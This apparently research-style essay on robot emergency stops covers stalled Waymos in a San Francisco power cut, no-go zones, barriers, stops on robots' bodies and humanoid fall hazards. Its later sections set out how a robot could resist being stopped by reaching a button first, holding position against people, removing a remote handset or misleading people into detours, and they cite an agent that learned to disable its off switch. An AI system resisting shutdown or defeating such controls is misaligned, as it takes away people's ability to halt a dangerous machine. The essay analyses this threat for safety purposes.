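Many robots have brakes that springs close when the power goes off, so a flat battery or an emergency stop locks the wheels. Other robots use their motors to stay in place. ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button* describes a wheeled robot that keeps applying motor torque after someone presses the button, so that it doesn't slide down a slope. This resembles a category 2 stop, which ISO doesn't accept as an emergency stop, but the concern about slopes is reasonable.

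So a worker who stops a delivery robot in front of the welding cell's panel may lock it in place there, blocking access to the cell's emergency stop. A manual brake release would help, provided that the worker knows where it is and the robot is not too heavy or too tightly wedged to move.

A fire or power cut can halt robots and send people running to electrical panels at the same moment, so a panel may be more likely to be blocked during an emergency than at other times. If blockages and emergencies were unrelated, a robot that blocks a panel for ten minutes a week would be in the way in only about one emergency in a thousand.

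### The San Francisco power cut

A single cause can make a whole fleet of robots block access at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to nearly a third of the city, and Waymo's robotaxis stalled in streets that emergency crews needed. This is only an analogy, because the crews were not trying to reach stop buttons, but it is much better documented than any case of a blocked panel.

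The cars could treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. With many cars asking at once, requests began to far exceed their normal volume at about 5 p.m., and cars stood at junctions waiting for answers.

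Waymo (2026) reported to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some because of ordinary congestion, and more than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, and the broadcaster KQED later described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars.

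Crews had to retrieve the rest. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesperson says the company's roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders moved two cars. The city counts at least four incidents for first responders.

The best evidence about emergency delays comes from fire department dispatch records, which the city's transport agency summarised in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They identify three cases:

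- Firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and found a Waymo blocking traffic. They had to spend time moving it so that more units could get in.
- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- A Waymo blocked a fire unit on its way to a building fire near Grant Avenue. Dispatchers called the company's emergency line at 5:43 p.m., and one was still on hold ten minutes later.

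The consequences of these well-established delays are unclear. The first crews reached the two fires within two and four minutes of being sent, so the cars delayed later units. SFMTA doesn't say what happened to the ambulance's patient or how long the second fire unit waited, though text messages in Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) narrow down that wait slightly. The mayor told Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine at 5:46 p.m., and the executive wrote later that evening that the reported locations had been clear before 7 p.m.

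The city also warned that its records were incomplete and that it was hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. It identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday.

The substation case happened more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so a shortage of remote staff probably doesn't explain it. It is also the case most like a blocked disconnect, because a stopped robot stood in the way of people responding to an electrical fire.

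To move a car, firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If a remote operator can't move it, the company may let the firefighters drive it. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told city supervisors that crews couldn't always reach the company by phone. One city employee spent 53 minutes on a call to the emergency line, mostly on hold.

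A firefighter can drive a Waymo once it has been released. But the taxi drivers' group SFTWA quotes an earlier warning from the transport agency that vehicles police and firefighters can't move without towing could have a much greater impact on life safety. Most warehouse and hospital robots have no steering wheel, and a worker who needs to reach a breaker behind one won't have towing equipment.

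Waymo has since changed its software so that it can alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut and the cars don't need to request help at dark traffic lights, according to Wang (2026) in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. That deals with one cause of stopping, but flooding is another. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that robotaxis stalled on flooded streets that day and that one blocked a junction. Waymo had reduced its fleet before the storm, which probably limited the obstruction but did not prevent it.

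### Rules about where robots may stop

The simplest countermeasure is a rule against stopping in front of safety equipment. Microsoft requires its staff to make sure mobile robots won't block emergency exits, fire alarms, fire extinguishers or emergency equipment. The rule doesn't name breaker panels, and it leaves the method to the people running the robot. They can choose where a working robot parks, charges and waits, but its battery could fail anywhere on its route. To keep a dead robot from blocking the equipment, they would also need to route it away from there.

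The company also requires someone with a direct line of sight to accompany or watch any mobile service robot that has no defined route. This puts a person nearby who can notice a fault and call for help. If the robot departs from its instructions, that person may be able to stop it, but possibly only after it has reached the panel.

California's more specific guidance tells hospitals not to park or charge guided vehicles in exit corridors or their alcoves. A cart passing through an exit doorway must leave at least half of the required opening free and must not prevent the doors from closing. When the fire alarm sounds, the cart should go to a designated holding room. If it meets a closed fire door, it must leave a clear zone at least as wide as the minimum corridor width.

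According to the guidance, halting every machine at once can be a poor response to an emergency because a halted cart stays in the corridor. Sending carts to a holding room works well as long as they can still drive and find their way. A cart won't get there if its battery is flat or its software doesn't respond to the alarm. The guidance also requires the alarm to cut power to automatic door openers, with exceptions only by approval. This limits where carts can go even if their software has failed, because the control is built into the building.

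Industrial sites have to work out more of this for themselves. R15.08 is the American safety standard for industrial mobile robots. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), its first part covers the robot, its second (R15.08-2) covers installation at a particular site, and its third, published in 2026, covers the user's responsibilities. R15.08-2 requires a risk assessment of the site. ISO 3691-4, the international counterpart for driverless trucks, has an annex on preparing the area where the trucks operate.

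A risk assessment can keep a panel clear only if the assessor thinks of a stopped robot as a hazard. Assessors look first for collisions and may consider the problem over once a robot has stopped safely. If they list a blocked disconnect, they weigh its severity against its likelihood, which they may underestimate by treating the robot's fault and the emergency as independent. A good assessment can lead a site to move a robot's route or charging station before anyone is at risk, but it has no effect on a robot that later leaves that route.

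### No-go zones

An engineer can also draw a no-go zone on the robot's map, and the planning software won't route the robot across the zone's edge. IoT Insider describes such "forbidden lines" as a standard option during set-up, and a whole fleet can share one map.

The zone needs to be larger than the legal clear space. Suppose the space is 0.9 metres deep, the robot's estimate of its position can be wrong by 0.3 metres, and it needs 0.5 metres to brake. The zone's edge should then be 1.7 metres from the panel. If the software tracks the centre of a robot one metre long, the edge should be another half metre out, at 2.2 metres. A hospital cart could then no longer pass through an aisle 2.5 metres wide, so the site would have to move either the route or the panel.

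A no-go zone with a sufficient margin keeps many accidental faults from blocking access to the panel. For example, a robot that never drives near the panel can't run out of battery there. But a robot that has lost track of its position may enter the zone while its software places it somewhere else.

San Francisco's experience suggests that temporary no-go zones can also fail. The city creates them in effect by sending robotaxi companies "avoid the area" messages, and it sent two about the Grant Avenue fire. Rabbitt described a Waymo that had nevertheless entered such an area and was encroaching on the crew's work. City departments asked for a direct link between the messages and the cars' software, but Waymo's representative wouldn't commit to one at the hearing. Even a direct link wouldn't move a car that had already broken down inside the area.

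A no-go zone works only if the map is intact and the robot follows it. Someone might edit the map, or a language model might send movement commands that bypass the route planner. A separate controller on the robot could enforce the boundary better, but it would still need reliable position data, and the software it restrains would have to be unable to change or override it.

### Posts, recesses and locked rooms

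Physical barriers don't depend on the robot's map. A row of posts in front of a panel, with 32-inch gaps for example, can keep out a 36-inch hospital cart and still let most people through. The posts have to be outside the clear space and strong enough to stop a loaded cart.

One gap between the posts is not enough, because a cart could stop against them and cover it. A five-foot cart parked lengthwise against them would cover nearly all of two 32-inch gaps separated by a slim post. With three gaps, a person could still squeeze past one end of the cart. Posts also work only against robots wider than people. A robot dog or narrow delivery robot can fit through any gap a worker can use.

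Recesses are less reliable. Setting a panel back into the wall keeps it out of the path of passing robots, but a robot that stops across the opening blocks all access. People are also tempted to park carts in a recess, which may be why California's guidance mentions alcoves. A recess therefore needs posts or a second way in.

A separate room works better for a supply disconnect. Hospital carts get through doors by triggering automatic openers, so a cart with no arm can't enter an electrical room whose door has only a handle, whatever its map shows. It could still break down outside and block the door, so the building would need a second entrance or a protected approach. A robot with an arm might turn the handle, and a lock that kept it out would also keep out any worker without a key.

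The most complete separation is a barrier between the robots' route and the area where people and their emergency stops are. Microsoft already requires a wall or barrier around robots that aren't designed to work with people, like the fence around the welding arm. If mobile robots have their own aisle, one can break down anywhere in it without blocking a panel or the path to one. The barrier also stops a robot that ignores its map, provided the robot can't climb over it, break through it or open a gate.

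Of these measures, only physical separation still works when the robot's software can't be trusted, but it makes robots less useful in a building where they are useful because they share the floor with people. Separation is also easier to provide for a disconnect, which can be in a protected room, than for an emergency stop button, which has to be within a few steps of the people in danger. In a shared workspace, the robot can often reach the button too.

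## Stops on the robot's own body and robots that carry their own power

A mobile robot also needs an emergency stop on its own body. The welding arm's button can stay on a panel because the arm never leaves its cell, but a robot that drives around a building can be far from any fixed button. Its operator could carry a wireless handset, but the handset may be in a drawer when the robot pins someone against a shelf, so ISO's requirement for a permanent stop on the machine is very important for mobile robots.

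An emergency stop on the robot's body is always close to the hazard, and nobody has to work out which machine it halts. But the stop moves with the robot, and a person has to approach the malfunctioning machine to press it.

### Coming within range of the limbs

The X2, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company AgiBot, is 1.31 metres tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. Its arms reach 44 centimetres, or 56 in the Ultra version, not counting the hands. AgiBot recommends keeping everyone at least a metre away. An adult's arm is roughly 70 centimetres long, so anyone touching the robot's body has to stand closer than the recommended distance, with at least a hand and forearm where the robot can hit them.

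The instructions for AgiBot's G2 robot contain a similar conflict. The company tells users to press the emergency stop button on the robot immediately in an emergency. In the same list, it warns them not to touch the robot's armpits, elbows or knees, not to put their feet near its wheels and not to stand between it and a wall. Each instruction is sensible, but a person whom the robot has backed against a wall can't follow them all.

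Some makers put the emergency stop button at the back of the robot. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop & Recovery* describes a red button on the rear of the RBQ, a four-legged robot. Kinova's *E-Stop* shows the button on the back panel of the MOVO, a wheeled robot with two arms. This is a reasonable place for it on a robot that mostly drives forwards and works with its arms in front, but a person the robot is heading towards has to get round it to reach the button.

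Someone who walks around a robot at 1.6 metres a second, one metre from its centre, covers about a quarter of the circle each second. A robot that turns on the spot at the same rate keeps a stop button on its back out of reach. A reception robot that turns to face the nearest visitor would do this even if it wasn't designed to protect the button.

A robot can also drive or walk away from someone trying to press the stop on its body. The X2's top speed is 1.5 metres a second. With a five-metre lead, it would take 50 seconds to catch at a walk of 1.6 metres a second, but only two seconds at a run of 4 metres a second. Most people could catch this robot unless they were injured or the aisle was full of pallets, but they couldn't catch one that moved faster than they could run.

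A robot can keep moving after someone presses the stop button. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* advises RBQ users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and more on a slope. The RBQ's legs don't lock once the power is off, so it can still slide or roll. Kinova's MOVO has no brakes in its arms or wheels. Its arms fall when the power goes off, and Kinova advises users to catch them from below with their own arms.

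### Buttons, handsets and phone apps

A remote stop lets people stop the robot without going near its limbs, and many makers provide one. Rainbow Robotics' *E‑Stop Basics* describes the company's RB-Y1, which comes with both a stop button and a remote stop. The stops on the other robots vary widely.

| Robot | Control on the body | Control elsewhere | What happens after a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
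| RBQ, four-legged (Rainbow Robotics) | Stop button on the rear | Button on a computer screen | The joints resist movement, and the robot may sink to the floor |
| MOVO, wheeled (Kinova) | Stop button on the back panel | Button on a joystick | The arms fall, and the base may roll on a slope |
| X2, two-legged (AgiBot) | Power button on the battery, at the back | Three buttons on a gamepad, or a phone app | The joints go limp, and the robot collapses |

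The X2's controls would be awkward to use in a hurry. To stop the robot from the gamepad, the operator presses L1, R1 and Create together. Two of those buttons, L1 and Create, make the robot wave its left arm when pressed with triangle. The phone app asks for a second confirmation before it triggers the emergency stop, which adds the pause for thought that ISO tries to eliminate. The operator has to press the power button briefly and then hold it for about five seconds, which would be difficult on a robot that is swinging its arms.

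AgiBot warns that a low gamepad battery can prevent the robot from changing modes. The gamepad also has no button that latches and holds a pair of contacts open, and another combination of buttons cancels the stop. AgiBot calls this function an emergency stop, but it lacks features that ISO requires of one.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In March 2026, a two-minute video spread of a humanoid robot dancing at a branch of the hot pot chain Haidilao in Cupertino, California. According to Fox LA's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*, the robot waved its arms and kicked its legs, moved too close to a table and slapped it, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tried to pull it away and couldn't. Two more joined in, but the robot kept marching in place while all three held it. Tangermann's *Robot Goes Berserk in California Restaurant, Dragged Away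 by Staff* adds that the employees had to duck to avoid its arms.

The robot kept going for about another minute after hitting the table, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*. Fox LA reports that staff eventually deactivated it and that it froze in the middle of a dance move.

Much of the rest is inference. One employee held the robot while looking at her phone, and most reporters only guess that she was searching for the robot's controls. TechCrunch's *Employees had to restrain a dancing humanoid robot after it went wild* (2026) says "perhaps", and Tangermann says "presumably". *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) states as fact that she was trying to open the control app. TechCrunch also wrote that the robot appeared to be an AgiBot X2 and might have had a kill switch that the staff didn't know how to use.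 Neither the restaurant nor AgiBot confirmed this in the reports.

Haidilao and an employee gave different accounts of the cause. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot was not "malfunctioning or out of control". It said a guest had asked staff to bring the robot closer to the table than usual, and the limited space affected its movement. According to Ngo's summary of the employee's account in The Mercury News, someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. The employee said the only damage was some spilled sauce. Both explanations could be true, and neither suggests that the robot was avoiding being stopped.

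If the robot was an X2, staff probably ended the dance with an ordinary control, because the X2's emergency stop makes its joints go limp and this robot froze in position. Even if staff knew about the emergency stop, they might have had good reason to avoid it, because using it would have dropped a 35-kilogram robot beside a table that could have held boiling soup.

The incident shows that a robot can make its controls hard to use by continuing its routine. It is weaker evidence about on-body stops, because nobody has established that this robot had one. If the only stop was on a phone or gamepad, the main problem was that nobody had it ready. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, quotes a viewer who asked why there was no big red button on the robot's back. A button there would probably have helped, since an employee was already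 holding the robot from behind.

### The allegations against Figure AI

Approaching a robot to press its stop is worthwhile only if the stop is likely to work, which certification is supposed to establish. A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, partly concerns this. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure AI fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

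The law firm DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) summarises Gruendel's complaint. He says he recommended in writing that the company maintain a certified emergency stop, and alleges that it discontinued safety certification efforts. He also alleges that it removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without the safety team's approval. DDG doesn't identify the feature.

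Another allegation concerns the danger of approaching a malfunctioning robot. Gruendel says one cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door, and DDG adds that it narrowly missed an employee.

Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* reports that Figure AI denies the claims. The company says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations are falsehoods it will discredit in court. There appears to have been no ruling, settlement or trial date by early December 2026, so the allegations remain untested. They concern a stop that might fail, not one that people can't reach. A robot with both problems would be more dangerous, because a person would take the risk of approaching it for a smaller chance of stopping it.

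### What the wall switch does to a robot with a battery

Someone who can't get near a robot might run to the electrical panel instead. That works for the welding arm, but a mobile robot runs on a battery, so opening the building's disconnect only prevents it from charging. AgiBot's manual tells users not to charge the X2 while it is switched on, so an X2 used as instructed never draws power from the building while walking.

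The robot's remaining running time then determines the delay:

running time = energy left in the battery ÷ power the robot uses

AgiBot says the X2's battery holds about 421 watt-hours and lasts about two hours when the robot walks continuously at 0.5 metres a second. At that rate, the robot draws about 210 watts on average.

| Charge when someone opens the disconnect | Time until the battery is empty | Distance the robot could walk |
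|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 hours | 3.6 km |
| 50% | 1 hour | 1.8 km |
| 15% (the warning light starts flashing) | 18 minutes | 540 m |

A robot will probably last longer if it stands still and less time if it runs or dances. Either way, it takes far too long to run down when someone may be hurt within seconds. Cutting off charging is more useful against a robot that people can keep away from, such as one in an empty warehouse, because they can wait for it to run down.

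They may have to wait longer if the robot can change its own battery, as the Chinese company UBTech's Walker S2 humanoid can. With the X2's two-hour running time and access to three charged spare packs, such a robot could continue for eight hours. If the disconnect also cuts power to the charger, the robot stops once it has used all the packs.

If the charger is on a circuit that the disconnect doesn't cut, a single spare pack might keep the robot running indefinitely. The X2's battery charges in at most an hour and a half and lasts about two hours, so one pack would be full before the other was empty. A site that relies on its disconnect should therefore put the chargers on the circuit it cuts and keep spare packs where the robot can't get them.

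The switch that disconnects the robot's power is on the robot. To remove an X2's battery, a person powers the robot off, then pulls the battery out by a handle at the back. This requires getting as close to the robot as pressing an on-body stop would, and it takes longer.

### Why cutting the power can be dangerous

Even if a person can cut a two-legged robot's power, the robot will then fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens, August 2026) points out that conventional safety engineering treats a machine without power as safe. A welding arm, for example, stays still after a stop even if every computer in the factory fails. A walking robot's safe state, however, is standing still in balance, which it can maintain only while its motors, sensors and balancing software all work. The paper calls this mismatch the fail-passive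 gap.

They built a test cell to find out where conventional methods stop working. A Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, picked up and put down a one-inch cube in a partly enclosed space of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, a light curtain covered the open side, and the cell had an ordinary emergency stop button. If someone crossed the curtain or pressed the button, a safety controller outside the robot sent it a wireless command to stop. Software on the robot's own computer received the command and signalled the balancing software to bring the robot to a standstill. The robot could move again only after a person reset the system by hand.

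Unlike a stop on the robot's body, this one lets a person press the button without going near the robot, but it depends on the robot's software. In a conventional Siemens system that Ding and colleagues used for comparison, two heavy-duty switches cut the power, with a calculated rate of about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. In the humanoid cell, balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has established a failure rate for it. The researchers therefore don't claim a safety rating for the whole system, although the equipment outside the robot can be assessed in the usual way.

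The worst-case reaction time was about 1.1 seconds, measured from the moment someone crosses the light curtain. Most of this was the time the robot took to come to rest, which ranged from 0.3 to 1 second. The total assumes normal wireless delays. If a message took as long as the cell's watchdog allows, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds.

The researchers give only a formula for the reaction distance, which is the robot's speed multiplied by the reaction time, plus its braking distance. At 0.5 metres a second, the robot travels 55 centimetres during the reaction time. They left measurements of the full stopping distance to a later study.

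The reaction time also determines how far the light curtain must be from the robot. The relevant ISO standard uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second, so a person could cover 1.76 metres before the robot had stopped. That is longer than the cell's shorter side, and the standard can add an allowance for what the curtain fails to detect. The gap closes faster if the robot is also walking towards the person.

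Stopping the robot more abruptly can knock it off balance. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. It could also fall later if its software fails while it is standing. The robot stopped without falling in all 12 trials in which the researchers interrupted communication, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in five.

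Software can't override the welding arm's stop button, but in the Siemens cell, stopping the robot depends on the same software that moves it. A single fault could both cause the emergency and prevent the stop, and a robot with a reason to keep going could ignore the command. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the balanced halt to a category 1 stop, but if the power stays on, the halt is closer to category 2 and wouldn't qualify as an emergency stop.

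AgiBot made the opposite choice for the X2, whose emergency stop lets the robot fall. This design depends less on the balancing software, but it gives people a reason to hesitate before using the stop. AgiBot repeatedly tells users not to trigger it outside an emergency and recommends a protective frame to catch the robot. Anyone standing beside an X2 has to consider where it will land. Four-legged robots are an easier case. The RBQ, for example, can sink to the floor from a lower and more stable position.

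As a compromise, the robot could sit down before it loses power. The X2 already does this in one of its ordinary shutdown procedures, which requires a bench 35 to 40 centimetres high and something to support its back. In an emergency, a separate timer could cut the power if the robot hadn't settled within a couple of seconds. The robot would then fall only if its software had failed to bring it to rest, but the timer and the power switch would have to work independently of that software.

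### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. According to the ISO proposal, the existing standards for driverless trucks and industrial robots don't address these robots' hazards.

By June 2026, ISO had begun consulting the responsible committee on a draft. Wider comments and voting come next, then final approval. Novanta, which takes part in the drafting, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that the work began in July 2025 and should take three years, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. A project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

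The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it wouldn't cover the robot in Cupertino. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A restaurant robot is closer to those covered by ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, which had a new edition in the final approval stage in mid-2026. A second part of ISO 25785 will cover installing balancing robots at a particular site. That part may matter more for access, because the position of the other stops depends on the site.

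China's industry ministry is consulting on plans for several mandatory national standards for humanoid robots, including one on electrical safety and one on mechanical safety, according to Zhou and Zhang (2026) in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. The ministry announced the consultation on 2 December 2026, and it runs until 9 December. It concerns whether to start these projects, so it is too early to know what the standards would require of an emergency stop.

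## What a robot would need to guard a stop against a person

A robot can block a panel just by breaking down in front of it. Guarding a stop is harder because the robot has to respond to a person trying to get past. It must recognise the stop, notice that someone is heading for it, get there first, and stay there when people push it or approach from two sides. Premise 2, that the machine is physically able to interfere, depends on whether a robot can do all this.

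### Recognising a stop and operating it

The best evidence on whether a robot can operate a disconnect comes from a laboratory study, *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026). In the study, a Unitree G1 humanoid operated two safety switches mounted side by side on a wall. The switches, which carried no electricity, were supply disconnects with a red handle on the side, of a kind common in homes and small businesses. The aim was to spare people from standing near equipment that might arc. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms and worked the handles with a rigid tool on its right wrist.

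The robot completed 10 of 12 operations. It failed in the last round at each of two standing positions, when the operator changed to the other switch without moving the robot's feet and the tool couldn't reach it.

A humanoid robot standing in the right place can reach a disconnect built for a human hand. If it can also work the handle, it could close a disconnect that a person has just opened. A worker who pulls the handle and runs to help a colleague can't be sure the power will stay off unless the switch is locked.

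The robot had little margin for error. While choosing where it should stand, Liu and colleagues found that moving it back about 19 centimetres put one of the switches out of reach. In a separate simulation, turning the panel five degrees without updating the robot's map made the robot miss the button it was trying to press with its finger.

The study does not show that the robot could act autonomously, because the operator chose the switch, people marked the cabinets and handles in the camera image beforehand, and the robot had finished walking before each set of trials began. No one competed with the robot for the handle, either. In one round, the software that kept the tool away from the wrong switch froze the arm for 61 seconds, until the operator intervened, which would have given a person plenty of time to reach the switch.

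Other robots need less help. Liu and colleagues cite 2025 work in which an autonomous robot used a trained neural network to operate the buttons and knobs of industrial switchgear. An emergency stop should be easier to find than most controls because its red and yellow colouring stands out to a camera as well as to a person. The language model that controlled Palisade Research's robot dog also responded to a picture of someone pressing a labelled button.

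A robot would find it harder to tell which machine a particular button stops, because that information may be only in a drawing or on a small label. But it could guard every red button it sees without knowing what each one stops, and a robot ordered to keep people out of a room can block access to the disconnect inside without recognising it.

### Noticing someone on the way

A much older experiment comes closer to guarding a button. In *Robot authority and human obedience*, Agrawal and Williams (2017) set up a two-armed PR2 robot as a security guard in a public building. It stood in front of an exit and the small button that people had to press to open the door at weekends. It tracked people's faces, estimated their distance and approach speed, and told them to use another exit 30 metres away. If someone kept coming, it raised its body and spread its arms, more quickly for a faster approach.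 It lowered its arms when the person backed off. The robot did all of this without a human operator.

The PR2 therefore moved in response to people to keep them from a button, which is most of what guarding involves. But the researchers had chosen the spot and programmed its reaction. For safety, they kept the robot's base still, left enough room for people to walk round it, and made the arms stop when anyone came close.

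Newer robots carry better sensors. Unitree's H1 humanoid has a laser scanner and depth cameras, according to NDTV's *China's Humanoid Robot Hits 10 Metres/Second Sprint*. Safety rules also encourage sensing, because a mobile robot that must stop for people has to detect them, and it could use the same signal to recognize that someone is approaching a panel. Designers can avoid giving the robot this information by putting the detection outside it, as Ding and colleagues did with the light curtain in their test cell.

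Detecting a person is easier than telling what the person is about to do. Suppose a hundred people walk past the welding cell's panel each day and one of them presses the stop. A robot that reacts to everyone has to leave its work a hundred times to prevent one press. In the condition for blocking, p × V > c, c then includes the work lost to a hundred interruptions, while the gain is still the value of preventing one press. The robot could wait until someone reaches for the stop, but it might then have less than a second to respond.

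### Getting there first

Several humanoids can now run faster than almost any factory worker, at least on a track. Global Times' *Unitree’s H1 robot hits 10 m/s sprint speed* describes a company video from April 2026 in which the H1 passes a speed meter at 10.1 metres a second. Unitree warns in the caption that the meter may be inaccurate, and NDTV reports that the company removed the robot's head and some other parts to save weight. In August, Unitree released a video of a newer humanoid, nicknamed Superman, reaching 12.66 metres a second, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026).

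| Robot | Mass | Speed | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot X2 | 35 kg | 1.5 m/s | Maker's specification |
| Tien Kung Ultra | Not given | 4.7 m/s on average | 100-metre race at the 2025 robot games, won in 21.50 seconds |
| MirrorMe Bolt | 75 kg | 10 m/s | Maker's claim, February 2026 |
| Unitree H1 | 62 kg | 10.1 m/s | Maker's track test with parts removed |
| Unitree Superman | Not given | 12.66 m/s | Maker's video |

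All the running speeds come from races or company demonstrations, not from robots doing a job. The race speeds are better evidence because the makers didn't choose when they were measured. Tien Kung Ultra finished a half-marathon in about 2 hours and 40 minutes in April 2025, an average of 2.2 metres a second.

Top speed matters less indoors, where a robot also has to stop. If floor friction can brake a robot with a force of half its weight, the robot needs about ten metres to stop from 10.1 metres a second. With the same friction, a robot that starts from rest eight metres from the button and has to stop in front of it can reach a peak speed of about 6 metres a second, which is still fast. Who arrives first depends on where the person and the robot start, and on how many buttons there are.

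Once the robot is at the button, it needs little speed. Suppose it stands half a metre from the wall and a person stands two metres from the wall, facing the button. If the person moves a metre to the side, the robot has to move only 25 centimetres to stay in between. If the person walks sideways at 1.6 metres a second, the robot can keep up at 0.4, which is well within the published speed of even the slow X2. This advantage shrinks as the person comes closer, and it then matters more whether either can reach around the other.

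### Holding the position

There is little published evidence on how well robots withstand being pushed. Jacobs reports in *This humanoid robot can almost run as fast as a human sprinter* that a 2024 version of the H1 could regain its balance after a kick. The article doesn't give the force of the kick, so it is weak evidence of how the robot would fare against a determined adult.

A robot guarding a stop must stay in place as well as upright. A two-legged robot often recovers from a push by taking a step, and if it steps backwards, it gives up ground. Suppose a 62-kilogram robot stands still with its heels ten centimetres behind its centre of mass, and someone pushes it backwards at a height of 1.2 metres. A steady push of about 11 pounds would start to tip it. The robot can resist a harder push by leaning into it, but it may fall forwards if the person suddenly steps aside.

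A robot that never tipped could still slide. Under the same assumption about friction, a push of about 40 pounds would move the X2 and about 70 pounds would move the H1, while a loaded hospital cart with locked wheels would take roughly 500 pounds. The cart would be a much better obstacle, although it has no arms and may not be able to recognise a stop. The humanoids respond better to people, but one or two adults could probably drag most of them away.

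The dancing robot in Cupertino, which three employees struggled to restrain, provides partial evidence of this from ordinary use. The incident shows that people may struggle to control a fairly small robot while trying to avoid its moving limbs. The robot was probably only following its routine, so the incident doesn't show how hard a robot could resist if it were programmed to hold a position.

A hand-operated stop mounted at the maximum height ISO allows is almost 40 centimetres above the X2's head, so a person could reach over the robot to press it. Most robot dogs are even shorter. A robot that stands right against an emergency stop button also risks pressing it, and someone could shove the robot backwards into it. Shoving the robot wouldn't work with a disconnect, because its handle has to be pulled or turned.

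Several people are harder to hold off than one. If two people stand four metres apart and two metres from the wall, their direct paths to the button are still a metre apart where they pass the robot. That gap is wider than a humanoid's shoulders. The robot might cover both paths by spreading its arms, but then one person could hold an arm while the other reaches past. A second robot would make the button easier to guard.

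### The hide-and-seek experiment

Machines can learn to keep opponents out without being taught how. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), OpenAI had two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of +1 at each step when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents were penalized for leaving the arena, but they earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team scored, so the hiders had time to prepare.

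After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together or against the walls and locking them in place to make shelters. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena during the preparation time and lock them there. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers later learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes before building anything.

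The locked ramps are the most relevant result, because the hiders removed in advance a tool that their opponents would need. A robot that carried away the handset for a remote stop would be doing much the same. The agents also divided the work. In the later stage, teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, in the preparation time than a lone hider did.

This is still far from evidence about real robots. The reward made the seekers the hiders' opponents, and building a shelter is close to what the hiders were rewarded for. A delivery robot is rewarded for deliveries, so it would first have to learn that people sometimes interfere with them. Riedl and Harrison's grid world is better evidence for that step, because their agent learned to disable the button without any reward for opposing anyone.

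The physical part was also much easier than it would be in a factory. The agents were spheres that could grab or lock a nearby object with a single command, and their software received the exact position and speed of everything in view. They also played 25 million games, which would take a real robot about 48 years at one game a minute without a break. Engineers could train the robot in simulation, but it would learn to guard a stop only if the simulation included people and a stop for them to press.

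### Holding people back without force

A robot too weak to hold off an adult might still delay one by speaking. In the security guard experiment, the PR2 at first only talked, tracked people with its head and held a sign saying the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people (78%) went to the other door. When it spread its arms and rose up instead of holding the sign, 29 of 48 (60%) did, a drop that could be due to chance. The second group rated the robot as more aggressive, but Agrawal and Williams found that perceived aggressiveness had no significant effect on whether people obeyed.

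These people obeyed when it meant only a short detour on a Sunday afternoon. In an emergency, walking the same 30 metres would take about 19 seconds. People who can see an accident might be much less willing to take the detour, but they might also believe a robot that wrongly told them the nearest panel was out of order.

People can also keep obeying a robot after they want to stop. In the experiments reported in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, about half of the participants continued a tedious task at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to quit.

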